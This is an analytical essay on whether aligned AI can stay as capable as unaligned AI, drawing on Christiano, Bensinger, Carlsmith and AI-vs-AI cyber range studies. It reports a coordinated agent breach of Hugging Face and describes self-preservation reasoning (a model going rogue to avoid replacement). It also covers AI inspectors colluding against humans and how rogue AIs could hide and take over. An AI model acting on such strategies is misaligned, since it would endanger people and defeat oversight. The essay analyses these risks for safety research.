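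A more basic limitation is that these figures compare developers rather than aligned and unaligned systems, and nobody has a list of which systems are which. The leading system may be misaligned. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Open-weight models also matter because anyone who downloads one can train its safeguards away. A four-month lag therefore roughly indicates how soon a capability reaches people who take no precautions, but it doesn't measure the alignment tax.

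### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's claim that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic also says that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May.

Both figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress, which fits the 26 percent figure quite well. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74 percent as long, so progress would be only about 35 percent faster.

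Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper's authors measure capability in points on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

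return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Greater efficiency means a developer needs less computing power to train a system of given ability. The authors estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return is 1. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, so gaining one more point on the index takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

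They tested this on the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey about another recent model, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were estimating their own productivity. Labour is also only one of the inputs to research.

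But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI had fully automated AI research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. This assumes that the return to research effort stays as high as past estimates and that no other bottleneck appears. Those estimates, from historical data in three areas of AI, put the return between 1.2 and 1.9. Any value above 1 means that a growing AI workforce more than makes up for good ideas getting harder to find.

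These estimates also show how uncertain the 15 percent threshold is. It would fall to about 13 percent with a return of 1.2 instead of 1, and to about 8 percent with a return of 1.9. The last figure is slightly below the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, though the comparison is rough because the two groups count research effort differently. Both groups conclude that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration, but neither has good enough data to say how far away it is.

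Several things could hold the loop back. Training runs can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with a system that transforms itself in weeks, although developers can also improve a model after its main training. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest better software alone could not produce an explosion if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether it does. Cunningham and colleagues write that AI progress may speed up first in work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and remain slow in messier fields.

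Forecasters differ widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a median of 8 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later moved its dates slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November sequel titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

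### What acceleration does to a small lead

A self-sustaining acceleration would make equal capability unstable. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, *E* is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Suppose two developers have the same fixed staff and computing power, but the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient as the follower's. The follower's efficiency is growing at a rate of 100 percent a year.

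- If *E* is 1, both grow at the same rate and the leader stays twice as efficient.
- If *E* is 0.5, the leader grows more slowly than the follower, and its lead shrinks to a factor of about 1.5 after two years.
- If *E* is 2, the leader grows faster because it is ahead. Its lead is a factor of three after three months and six after less than five months. At the end of the sixth month, the formula gives it infinite efficiency, so some bottleneck must intervene before then.

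Exact equality would last in all three cases, since two identical developers would grow identically. But exact equality is unlikely, and Christiano asks only that aligned AI do things "about as well" as unaligned AI. That standard is safe when *E* is below 1, because small shortfalls shrink. When *E* is above 1, a small initial alignment tax could become very large. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in power. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

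The example leaves out what developers learn from one another. Followers read published research, hire the leader's staff, and use the leader's products in their own work. If this let a follower repeat in a week what took the leader a month, the lag in months would shrink as progress sped up, and the ratio need not grow. A leader that kept its best system and its methods secret would lose much less of its lead. It could also widen that lead by reinvesting its revenue in more computing power. Chan and colleagues think the spread of technology might help preserve the balance between rivals, but they do not estimate how strong this effect would be.

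Acceleration could also favour the aligned side. If the leading developer were careful and its alignment methods worked at every level of capability, the same feedback would widen its lead over reckless competitors. The aligned side would then be more capable, and the leader would have the power to carry out a pivotal act whether or not anyone had planned one.

The current evidence therefore moderately favours Christiano's view. Developers are close together, and no one has shown that the loop sustains itself. Even in the projection of a tenfold pace, the speed-up builds over about eighteen months after full automation, which is slower than the jump of a few weeks that would make everyone else's AI irrelevant. It is still fast enough to be dangerous, since at ten times today's pace developers would make as much progress in four months as they now make in 40.

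### Calendar years and subjective centuries

How long parity has to last depends on what people need to get done in the meantime. Christiano measures this period in subjective time, and Bensinger in calendar years. A reader of the thread asked Christiano what he meant, and an essay he had linked, *Handling destructive technology*, contains the answer.

In the essay, Christiano imagines a sceptic who asks what chance society has of sorting out its problems by 2047 if it hasn't done so by 2045. He replies that the number of calendar years doesn't really matter. If a complex ecology of machines does science and most other things ten times as fast as modern society, about twenty years of work would get done in those two years.

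Later in the thread he made a far bolder guess, that five years might hold many subjective millennia. At ten times the present pace, five years would hold only fifty years of work. Fitting in even two millennia would require an average pace 400 times today's.

Christiano requires only that the AI represent human interests well enough that "the AI had 100 years to think" means something, even if it doesn't think like a person. He added that people without such AI are not in the world of competitive alignment and are probably dead anyway. So he cannot use subjective time to show that parity will last. A century of machine thought helps people only if aligned AI stays as capable as unaligned AI throughout, and people who raise the hard-takeoff objection dispute that it would.

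Destructive technology would also speed up, and human institutions might not speed up with it. Suppose that AI does its share of the work of government 100 times as fast as people do, and that a fraction *h* of the work still needs people at their ordinary speed. The overall speed-up is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/100).

If people must do half the work, institutions can make only about ten years of progress in five calendar years. If people must do a tenth, that rises to about 46 years. To make 250 years of progress in the same time, people would have to hand over 99 percent of the work. Making the AI faster helps very little here, because with a tenth of the work left to people, even infinitely fast AI could not fit more than fifty years of progress into five.

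AI could draft a treaty, simulate its effects and translate it in an afternoon, but a parliament may still want months to debate it, and inspectors have to travel to the sites. Cunningham and colleagues list regulators, democratic procedures, laws and infrastructure among what might lag behind a rapid acceleration. Governments could remove some of these delays by giving AI the authority to decide, but Chan and colleagues observe that automating the functions of a state means someone needs fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

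The best reply on Christiano's behalf is that attackers also depend on slow steps. A new weapon may need experiments, rare materials and a factory. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. They expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI where the whole contest is digital. The danger arises when defence has more slow steps than attack. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

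The amount of subjective time in a calendar year therefore depends on the task, so Bensinger's five years do not correspond to a single number of subjective centuries. His timescale is a better guide for anything that needs public consent or a mass vaccination, while Christiano's is better for alignment research, software repair and drafting agreements.

Institutions can also prevent the race from starting. A reader of the 2016 essay objected that a society in good order could still fail against something superhuman. Christiano answered that in a society completely in order, nobody would get as far as building a powerful unsafe AI. He described an agency that controlled all semiconductor factories and powerful computers. He thought it would not have to watch everybody, because secretly building a rival chip industry would take groups of hundreds of people. Other readers called this a nightmarish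 dictatorship and pointed out that controls on nuclear technology had not stopped North Korea. Christiano said he was describing what was possible, not recommending it.

Whatever its political merits, the sketch shows how a slow institution could restrain a fast technology. The agency would not have to think as quickly as an AI if it already controlled the supply of chips, which every AI needs and nobody can build quickly. The agency would have to be in place early, and better algorithms would weaken its control by reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace ordinary policymaking, so they likewise want governments to prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

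## Whether the aligned side can use its capability as freely

Two AI systems can be equally good at planning, programming and engineering, yet one can do worse in a conflict because it has to keep people alive, defer to their wishes and obey their laws. Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, this disadvantage is small. In his 2019 post, he listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and said how much most of them worried him.

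He thought the most important was the difficulty of alignment itself, which doesn't arise here because we are assuming that aligned AI is as capable as the strongest unaligned AI. Three others have little to do with whether people survive the next few decades: values that drift from one generation to the next, institutions that come to pursue their own ends, and strange incentives that would arise if many civilisations like ours exist inside simulations. The remaining seven could all affect survival.

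### Keeping people alive and in charge

Christiano points out that an aligned AI needs people to stay alive, because they want to live and because it may have to ask them what they want. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't need people, so it can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems they depend on. People can't make the same threat in return, because a plague doesn't hurt software. This breaks the symmetry that the 99-to-1 result depends on.

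Christiano says the asymmetry could also favour people, since AI relies on a lot of complex infrastructure. For the extreme case, he suggests putting people in storage and reviving them later, which nobody can do yet. He thinks this would work, but that most people would hate it and that it almost certainly won't be necessary.

One reader objected that the argument missed a rogue AI's obvious strategy of hiding and then killing nearly everyone in a single strike. People could in principle strike first, but only if they knew the AI existed. Someone replied that the assumption requires only that people have some equally good strategy, not the same one, and that Christiano's list already covers the problem. The list does cover it, but doesn't provide an equally good strategy.

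An attacker could use persuasion to defeat an aligned AI without fighting it. If the AI does whatever Paul wants, an enemy can change what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under tight controls, but Christiano expects people to find this much more burdensome than physical isolation. He also worries that some values are easier to argue for than others. A simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win converts faster than anything subtle, and people with subtle values can't copy that advantage. He ranked this above human fragility because it matters even before AI is powerful. If an ideology won over 39 of the 99 groups in Taylor's game, it would leave a coalition of 60, which the theorem guarantees only half the prize.

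People also want things other than influence. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI with 1 percent of the world's resources uses all of them to influence the future, while humans use only a tenth of their 99 percent. That puts 9.9 percent of the world's resources against the AI's 1 percent, so the AI might end up with about a tenth of the influence. By the same arithmetic, people who use a tenth of their resources for defence can survive an attack by the AI only if defending takes no more than 9.9 times the resources that attacking does.

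Christiano considers this a one-time loss that a majority could partly recover, for example by taxing savers, and he doubts that it matters much, though he isn't confident. Whether the loss happens only once depends on who does the spending. If a tenth of human wealth belongs to patient people who reinvest all their income, as the AI does, their wealth stays at 9.9 times the AI's. If everyone reinvests a tenth of their income and investments return 10 percent a year, human wealth grows by 1 percent a year and the AI's by 10 percent, so the AI catches up in about 54 years. A very fast economy might offer returns of 100 percent a year, in which case the AI would catch up in less than eight years.

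### Threats and gambles

Bargaining is one failure that Christiano could imagine being "a big deal", though he had no firm view. He describes a world in which 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, which is a threat the majority cannot copy.

Let the whole world be worth 100 to whoever controls it, and a destroyed world be worth nothing to anyone.

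1. Before the threat, the majority has 99 and the minority has 1.
2. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50.
3. If it refuses, it keeps 99 when the minority is bluffing and nothing when the minority is serious. With a probability *p* that the threat is serious, refusing is worth 99 × (1 − *p*) on average.
4. Giving in is therefore better whenever *p* is above about 49.5 percent.
5. The minority risks its single unit to gain 49 more. Even if it always carries out the threat after a refusal, threatening pays as long as the majority gives in more than 2 percent of the time.
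6. If the majority makes the same kind of threat to get the minority's last unit, it risks 99 to gain 1. That pays only if the minority gives in more than 99 percent of the time.

If the 99 groups tried to copy the minority anyway, each of the 100 players would demand half the world. The demands would add up to fifty times the whole world, so they could not all be met. Either the threats would be bluffs or the world would end.

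The majority can visibly commit to refusing. A minority that believes the commitment has nothing to gain by threatening. But the minority can also commit to carrying out its threat, and if both sides commit before learning of the other's commitment, everyone dies. Giving in isn't safe either, since nothing prevents a second demand or a second blackmailer. The majority would do best to make sure that nobody can destroy the world, which brings back the problem Bensinger started with.

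On AXRP, Christiano described a future with a misaligned AI as some compromise between paperclips and human flourishing, and said the terms may be very bad for humans if the AI is far more competent. In the example above, neither side is more competent, but the terms are still bad for humans because the minority has little to lose and so does well.

A reckless AI that is indifferent to loss can also use productive but dangerous methods that others avoid. Suppose a method doubles its user's output but has a 1 percent chance of destroying the world. If one of 100 AIs uses it, the risk is 1 percent. If the other 99 copy the method to keep up, and the risks are independent, the total risk rises to 63 percent.

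Christiano did not think recklessness was a big problem. It seemed to him much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, and he did not think people who would do it on purpose were rare enough to make accidental extinction more likely. He warned that this depends on the technology of the day and that he could easily be wrong. Wei Dai replied that people who want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, should then be listed separately, since they could build AI with the same aim. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

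An AI's situation can also give it good reason to gamble. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a system that wants to survive but expects its developers to delete it should prefer even a small chance of a successful takeover to certain defeat. Toby Ord, a philosopher quoted there, says a model that knows its developers will replace it within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance. People with aligned AI have no similar reason to risk everything. But the same pressure should make some rogue AIs attack while they are still weak enough to lose, and a failed attack would warn everybody else.

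### An AI that respects its users' mistakes

Dai objected more generally that people make many mistakes an ideal strategist would not. If an aligned AI respects these mistakes because it is corrigible, it will do much worse than an AI that understands its user's real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. Unaligned AIs would also take advantage of the mistakes. People can't adopt a strategy they are unable to understand, and this failing is particularly damaging to strategy-stealing.

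Christiano replied that his kind of AI would serve short-term preferences, by which he meant something like making the user money and keeping the user in control of it, or, better still, acquiring flexible influence for the user. He did not mean an instruction like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower preferences, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing one bug without introducing others. He suspected that the phrase's meaning shifted to suit the argument, so that the AI seemed safe when the preferences were narrow and competitive when they were broad. Christiano answered that the narrow examples came from intermediate stages of training. The final AI people used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources were valuable reflected everything that unaligned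 AIs knew.

The AI would follow the user's *preferences on reflection*, by which Christiano meant what the user actually prefers rather than what they say. Someone who doesn't know that a mineral will be decisive in two years would still, on reflection, want the AI to buy it. This removes much of the handicap, because the user no longer needs to understand why the AI makes each purchase.

Dai then asked what would happen if someone tried to switch the AI off while it believed that this person would, on reflection, want it to keep running. He thought it would resist, and so would not be corrigible in the sense MIRI's researchers used. Christiano answered that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where they would not prefer it on reflection. That is sensible engineering, but it restores some of the handicap, because the AI must then obey a mistaken order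 to stop.

Dai's last example was a game of chess against a superhuman AI. Dai might know in general that his opponent was getting better positions, but he could respond only by letting his own AI choose every move and play simply to win. Christiano thought that if the user and the AI both understood this argument, the AI would gather whatever resources its rivals found useful. He then said he wouldn't have time to continue.

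The exchange did not settle how much an AI can decide for people while they still control it, or whether it can reliably learn how its users would want to reflect. Dai saw the second as a separate assumption and was not sure anyone had defended or even stated it. Christiano conceded that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and that the plan was most likely to fail because the AI was not. This is a problem for the argument about parity, because people will lose the chess game if they insist on understanding each move, and handing every move to the AI is safe only if it has understood them correctly.

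### A day's wait for approval

Even a user who trusts the AI may have to approve what it does. Consider two identical systems, each carrying out a plan of 100 steps that take an hour each. The unaligned one finishes in a little over four days. The aligned one has to wait a day whenever it asks for approval, so its speed depends on how often it must ask:

| When people approve | Time to finish |
|---|---|
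| Never | 4 days |
| Once, for the whole plan | 5 days |
| After every ten steps | 14 days |
| Before every step | 104 days |

The two systems would get identical scores on any test that measured how well they perform an individual step.

In an emergency, a delay in responding can matter more than the size of the initial advantage. If defenders control 99 times as many machines as a rogue AI that doubles its number every six hours, waiting a day for permission to respond cuts their lead to about six to one. After two days, the rogue AI has more than twice as many machines as they do.

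People could avoid the wait for approval by giving it in advance, as they do with fire brigades, which may break down a door without asking the owner. Advance approval works only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen, and an attacker can look for one it doesn't cover. Broader approval leaves fewer gaps but gives the AI more opportunity to do harm by mistake.

The law also imposes delays. In many countries it is a crime to break into someone else's computer, even to remove malicious code. Courts can grant exceptions. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned American servers, about six weeks after Microsoft had disclosed the flaws that let the hackers in. The warrant did not cover servers abroad. Christiano's last resort, in which an aligned AI takes over every vulnerable machine before a hostile AI can, would need broader permission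 than any court has given.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives several reasons why good AGIs might fail to protect the world from bad ones, including people's lack of trust in the good AGIs, limited resources, and an imbalance between attack and defence. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remedies he considers are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible. A non-corrigible defender wouldn't have to wait a day for approval, but it also wouldn't have to stop if its owners discovered that they had been wrong to trust it.

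### Values that are handicaps in themselves

Approval might become unnecessary if people trusted their AI completely, but their values would still limit what it could do. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates the disadvantage of having to make an AI pursue good values from the disadvantage of acting on those values. Alignment research could eliminate the first without reducing the second. For example, a fully aligned AI would share its owner's refusal to lie or steal, and may therefore lose to an AI that does both.

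Carlsmith gives several other examples. Good agents may have to protect frail human bodies, and they may reject a winning strategy because it involves suffering or tyranny. They may also lose time considering whether they are making a mistake, and spend resources making sure their values don't change. Dai had earlier raised the possibility that an unaligned AI might use methods that cause suffering so that decent people would not copy them. Christiano was not sure this was possible.

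Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent with what he calls "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Even a paperclip maximiser would object to the waste, so people and the maximiser could agree not to do this. They couldn't make that agreement with the locusts, which want to burn the galaxy. Ordinary arms races give everyone a reason to cooperate because they make everyone worse off, but the locusts have no such reason. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require people to stop such agents from arising or growing strong, and that the control needed to do so is frightening too.

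When an audience member suggested that bad agents might also have values that hold them back, Carlsmith admitted that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could search through every possible set of values for one that beats yours, whereas the actual competitors may be less suited to winning. A commenter on the published talk put the chance that war in space favours the defender at perhaps 80 percent, and concluded that ignoring the locusts entirely would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value.

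The moral constraints matter much more than the locusts for survival in the next few decades, and they are partly within people's control. Many people who would never poison a water supply would accept a temporary curfew to stop someone else from poisoning it. An aligned AI could ask its owners in advance which constraints they would relax in an emergency, but owners who relaxed enough of them would give up some of what they wanted to defend.

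### What the legitimate side gains

A rogue AI is also handicapped by having to hide. A company with an aligned system can openly rent a data centre, hire engineers, borrow money and call the police. To rent a data centre, a rogue AI has to invent a customer, pay with money it has stolen or earned under a false name, and hope that nobody investigates its electricity use. If secrecy lets it use only a tenth of the machines it controls, it gets a tenth of the output that an equally capable aligned system could get from the same number of machines.

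Numbers matter a lot when two sides are equally capable. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could win without superintelligence by outnumbering people, controlling more resources, and then coordinating against them. The same argument favors the aligned side when capabilities are equal, because aligned systems that run openly on most of the world's chips outnumber a fugitive system.

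The majority can also stop the minority, as Christiano points out. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond. He is writing about a human organisation with offices, staff and friends in government. An escaped AI has none of these, so the early stages should be even harder for it, though it has no employees who might report it.

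The need for secrecy slows the rogue AI only while it prepares to attack, whereas the need for approval slows the defenders mostly after the attack has begun, when delay does the most harm. The argument from legitimacy, like the rest of Christiano's case, therefore applies mainly to an AI that must grow before it can attack. Legitimacy gives no protection against an unaligned system that never has to hide because its owner, perhaps a government, believes it is aligned.

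### Whether AIs would cooperate against people

Unaligned AIs can gain an advantage that no individual system has if they can work together more closely than people with aligned AI. Christiano suggests that two AIs whose goals can be written down precisely could agree to pursue an exact compromise between those goals. People who don't yet know what they want can't do that, so they need some way to govern the resources they pool. Humans with 99 percent of the world's resources might then be unable to form 99 coalitions as efficient as one formed by AIs with the other 1 percent.

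Christiano expected people to coordinate fairly well. They could divide the proceeds of a joint project, let members vote to forbid certain uses, or hold a lottery. If 99 owners with equal shares pool everything and draw one winner, each has the same expected share as before, and the winner can act without negotiating. He noted that such arrangements work much better among people with similar preferences who trust one another. Lottery losers would need that trust, because their survival would depend on the winner. Dai thought coordination might be hard, even in the long run.

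Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster makes a stronger claim about superintelligent systems. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would all cooperate with one another and not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He concludes that people can't use AIs to check each other. In his example, one AI secretly wants staples and designs nanotechnology, and another AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the design. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves the design. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it approves the design and humanity loses.

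The example depends on an inspector that will take a bribe. An aligned inspector doesn't want half the universe and would report the offer. So Yudkowsky's argument is very strong against a plan that relies on many *unaligned* AIs to keep each other in check, but much weaker against Christiano's world, in which most of the systems are aligned and as capable as the rest. Those aligned systems could presumably also read one another's code, and make agreements for their owners that the owners could never verify themselves.

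Their owners may not want such agreements. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* considers rival groups, such as tech billionaires or states, that each have a corrigible superintelligence. The AIs would be no more moral and no less confrontational than the people they serve, and would pursue those people's goals with superhuman skill in what looks like a winner-take-all contest. An American system and a Chinese one might both be able to prove that they will keep a treaty, but only if each government lets the other inspect its AI, which is its most valuable secret.

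*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) takes a position between Yudkowsky's view and that of the Foresight Institute, which hopes, in its book *Gaming the Future*, that a variety of AIs will create checks and balances like those in the American constitution. The post agrees that AIs will probably cooperate better with each other than with people, since they could exchange pieces of their internal representations instead of putting ideas into words. It compares people to cats, which have trained humans to feed them and take them to the vet, but can't join the conversations in which humans decide to spay them.

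The post also gives reasons why a full merger of goals might come late. An AI's values may not fit any explicit formula, and one AI may be unable to tell whether another is lying about the code it runs. Evolution selected humans heavily for understanding other humans, whereas developers will probably put less emphasis on such skills in AI. The post therefore argues that close cooperation is fairly unlikely at roughly human levels of ability. The later coordinated attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence against this, but it is weak evidence about rivals with different goals because those agents all came from one company.

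Developers can also make collusion harder. The post describes several methods from Eric Drexler, a researcher who proposed building advanced AI as a set of specialised services. Several different systems propose answers, and several different critics examine them, so any one critic can expose a deception. Each system starts without memories of earlier tasks and receives only the information its own task requires. If ten critics each had an independent 50 percent chance of joining a conspiracy, all ten would join about once in a thousand times, whereas ten copies of the same model might all join half the time. According to the post, the drawbacks of these methods are bearable, but a typical developer probably wouldn't accept them without pressure. The post estimates a 50 percent chance that Drexler's ideas would provide enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

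At human-level ability, neither aligned nor unaligned AIs have a clear advantage in cooperation. If AIs become able to verify each other's commitments, unaligned ones could use that ability at once, while aligned ones would first need permission from owners who distrust one another.

### Equal scores or equal results

"Equal capability" could mean that two systems score the same on the same tasks, or that they do equally well when they fight each other with the same resources. Bensinger's phrase, "exactly as powerful", could mean either. If it means equal results with everyone still alive, it already includes most of the safety that people hoped parity would provide, and his claim that the aligned side must act immediately or die becomes hard to state. It is more useful to define equal capability as equal scores and count the handicaps separately.

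Some of the handicaps only change the ratio of forces. Suppose the aligned side has 99 units of resources and a rogue AI has one. If the aligned side spends a tenth of its resources on defence, and waiting for approval halves what those resources achieve, it has about five effective units. If secrecy cuts the rogue AI's output by nine-tenths, it has a tenth of a unit, and the ratio is still about 50 to one. When the rogue AI stops hiding, the ratio falls to five to one. These numbers are invented, but they show that the aligned side can stay ahead under quite heavy handicaps if it starts with a large majority rather than a bare one.

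This calculation doesn't cover a threat to destroy the world or a plague that spares computers, because extra resources don't offset these unless the defender can use them to block the attack. Ordinary capability tests don't measure either kind of handicap. Researchers could measure the first kind by giving two copies of the same model opposite roles and requiring only the defender to wait for approval and keep its users' services running.

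## Attack and defense between equal AIs in software

Researchers have begun to set copies of the same AI model against each other on computer networks, with one copy trying to break in and the other trying to keep it out. For one kind of attack, these contests are the closest thing so far to a direct test of Bensinger's claim about attackers. In theory, which side wins depends on how hard both sides search for flaws, though many people would expect the attacker to win because it needs only one flaw in a program, while the defender has to deal with all of them.

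### What happens as both sides search harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides of a conflict invest more. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, they found that extra investment on both sides helps the attacker while the defence still has gaps, and helps the defender once the gaps begin to close. For example, a wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, if the attacker can go round the shorter wall.

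In the model of cyberattacks, the attacker wants *zero-days*, which are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. A program has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, and neither has run out of flaws to find, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

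| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaw, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days. Once the defender has found all ten flaws, the attacker has no zero-days.

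Garfinkel and Dafoe count zero-days, as in the middle column. The last column is less encouraging, because an attacker who needs only one zero-day still has a 90 percent chance of having one when both sides have found nine flaws out of ten. The defender does worse with large programs. If each side finds 99 percent of a thousand flaws, the attacker still expects about ten zero-days. Some attacks need several flaws at once, which helps the defender. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, exploited four zero-days in Windows.

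The defender does much better when it has more resources than the attacker. If the defender can find ten flaws while the attacker finds five, the attacker has none left to exploit. A large coalition with aligned AI could therefore reach the safe end of the table long before a small opponent had found most of the flaws, but only if the coalition spent its resources on searching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the theory's favourable result for defenders assumes that companies invest in defence, and many don't.

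The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools' discoveries might well overlap more than those of human experts. Equal capability could increase the overlap further. If both sides ran the same AI in the same way and found the same five flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days instead of the expected 2.5.

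Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers add them all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defence would be decisively favoured in the long run if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers add them. Developers have an advantage because they can search new code before releasing it, when an outside attacker usually can't see it.

### The same model on both sides

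Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a commercial hacking platform. In each match, two teams had identical vulnerable machines. Each team used one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's, and all the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had administrator passwords, while the attackers started with only the target's address.

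This gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. The attackers got in 13 times, or 28 percent. The success rate for defence depends on what counts as success:

- In 25 cases (54 percent), the defender patched at least one flaw.
- In 11 cases (24 percent), it also kept the service fully available.
- In 7 cases (15 percent), it did both and no attacker got in.

Defence looks about twice as easy as attack by the loosest standard and about half as easy by the strictest, but only the first difference was statistically significant. The sides may still have been unequal by the other standards, because 46 attempts are too few to tell. When defenders had to keep the service available, for example, the results were consistent with anything from a 22-point advantage for attackers to a 14-point advantage for defenders.

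The strictest standard also makes the defenders look worse than they were. No attacker got into 33 of the 46 machines, but 26 of those defences did not count as successful because the defender either patched nothing or let the service fail at some point. The attackers may have run out of time, as 15 minutes is short for an attack with several stages. People also had to redirect some of the agents. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which covers matches between different models, also reports success rates of only 20 to 40 percent, with defence lower still.

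A successor study used a stronger model and larger networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack practice networks with and without another copy of the model defending them. They scored the attacker by how many *flags* (markers hidden on the target machines) it captured. With no defender, it captured all six flags on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 on a network of 30 machines.

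Defending a single machine made little difference, because the attacker went through a neighbouring machine with the same flaw. The attacker still captured four flags on the small network and 18 to 21 on the large one. But it captured no flags when every machine had its own defender, or when one defender controlled all of them. One defender controlling all 30 machines cost $1.31 to run.

These perfect scores are less impressive than they look. On the larger network, the defenders set every machine to refuse connections, which made all the servers unreachable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates "true" defence, which removes the flaw and keeps the service running, from "fake" defence, which stops an attack only because the patch broke the service. Flag counts don't show which kind of defence was used, and the perfect score on the 30 machines would probably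 count as fake.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic practice networks built for professional training, and scored the attacker by how many machines it took over. The defender had administrator passwords, complete network plans and a 30-minute head start. On a simulated company network, the unopposed attacker took over 11 machines in about four hours. Against a defender, it took over only six in about 12 hours, but it still gained control of the accounts for the whole network. The defender had changed the passwords but left the default passwords on its own monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of the new ones.

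On a simulated network shared by a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had fully contained it after 48 minutes. The attacker took over no machines in nearly seven hours, whereas an earlier attacker facing no defender eventually took over 16. However, the earlier attack took about 48 hours over five sessions, and captured only three machines in the first session, which lasted about four hours. A much weaker model defending the network also kept the attacker out completely, even though it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. The network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts seem to have provided most of the protection.

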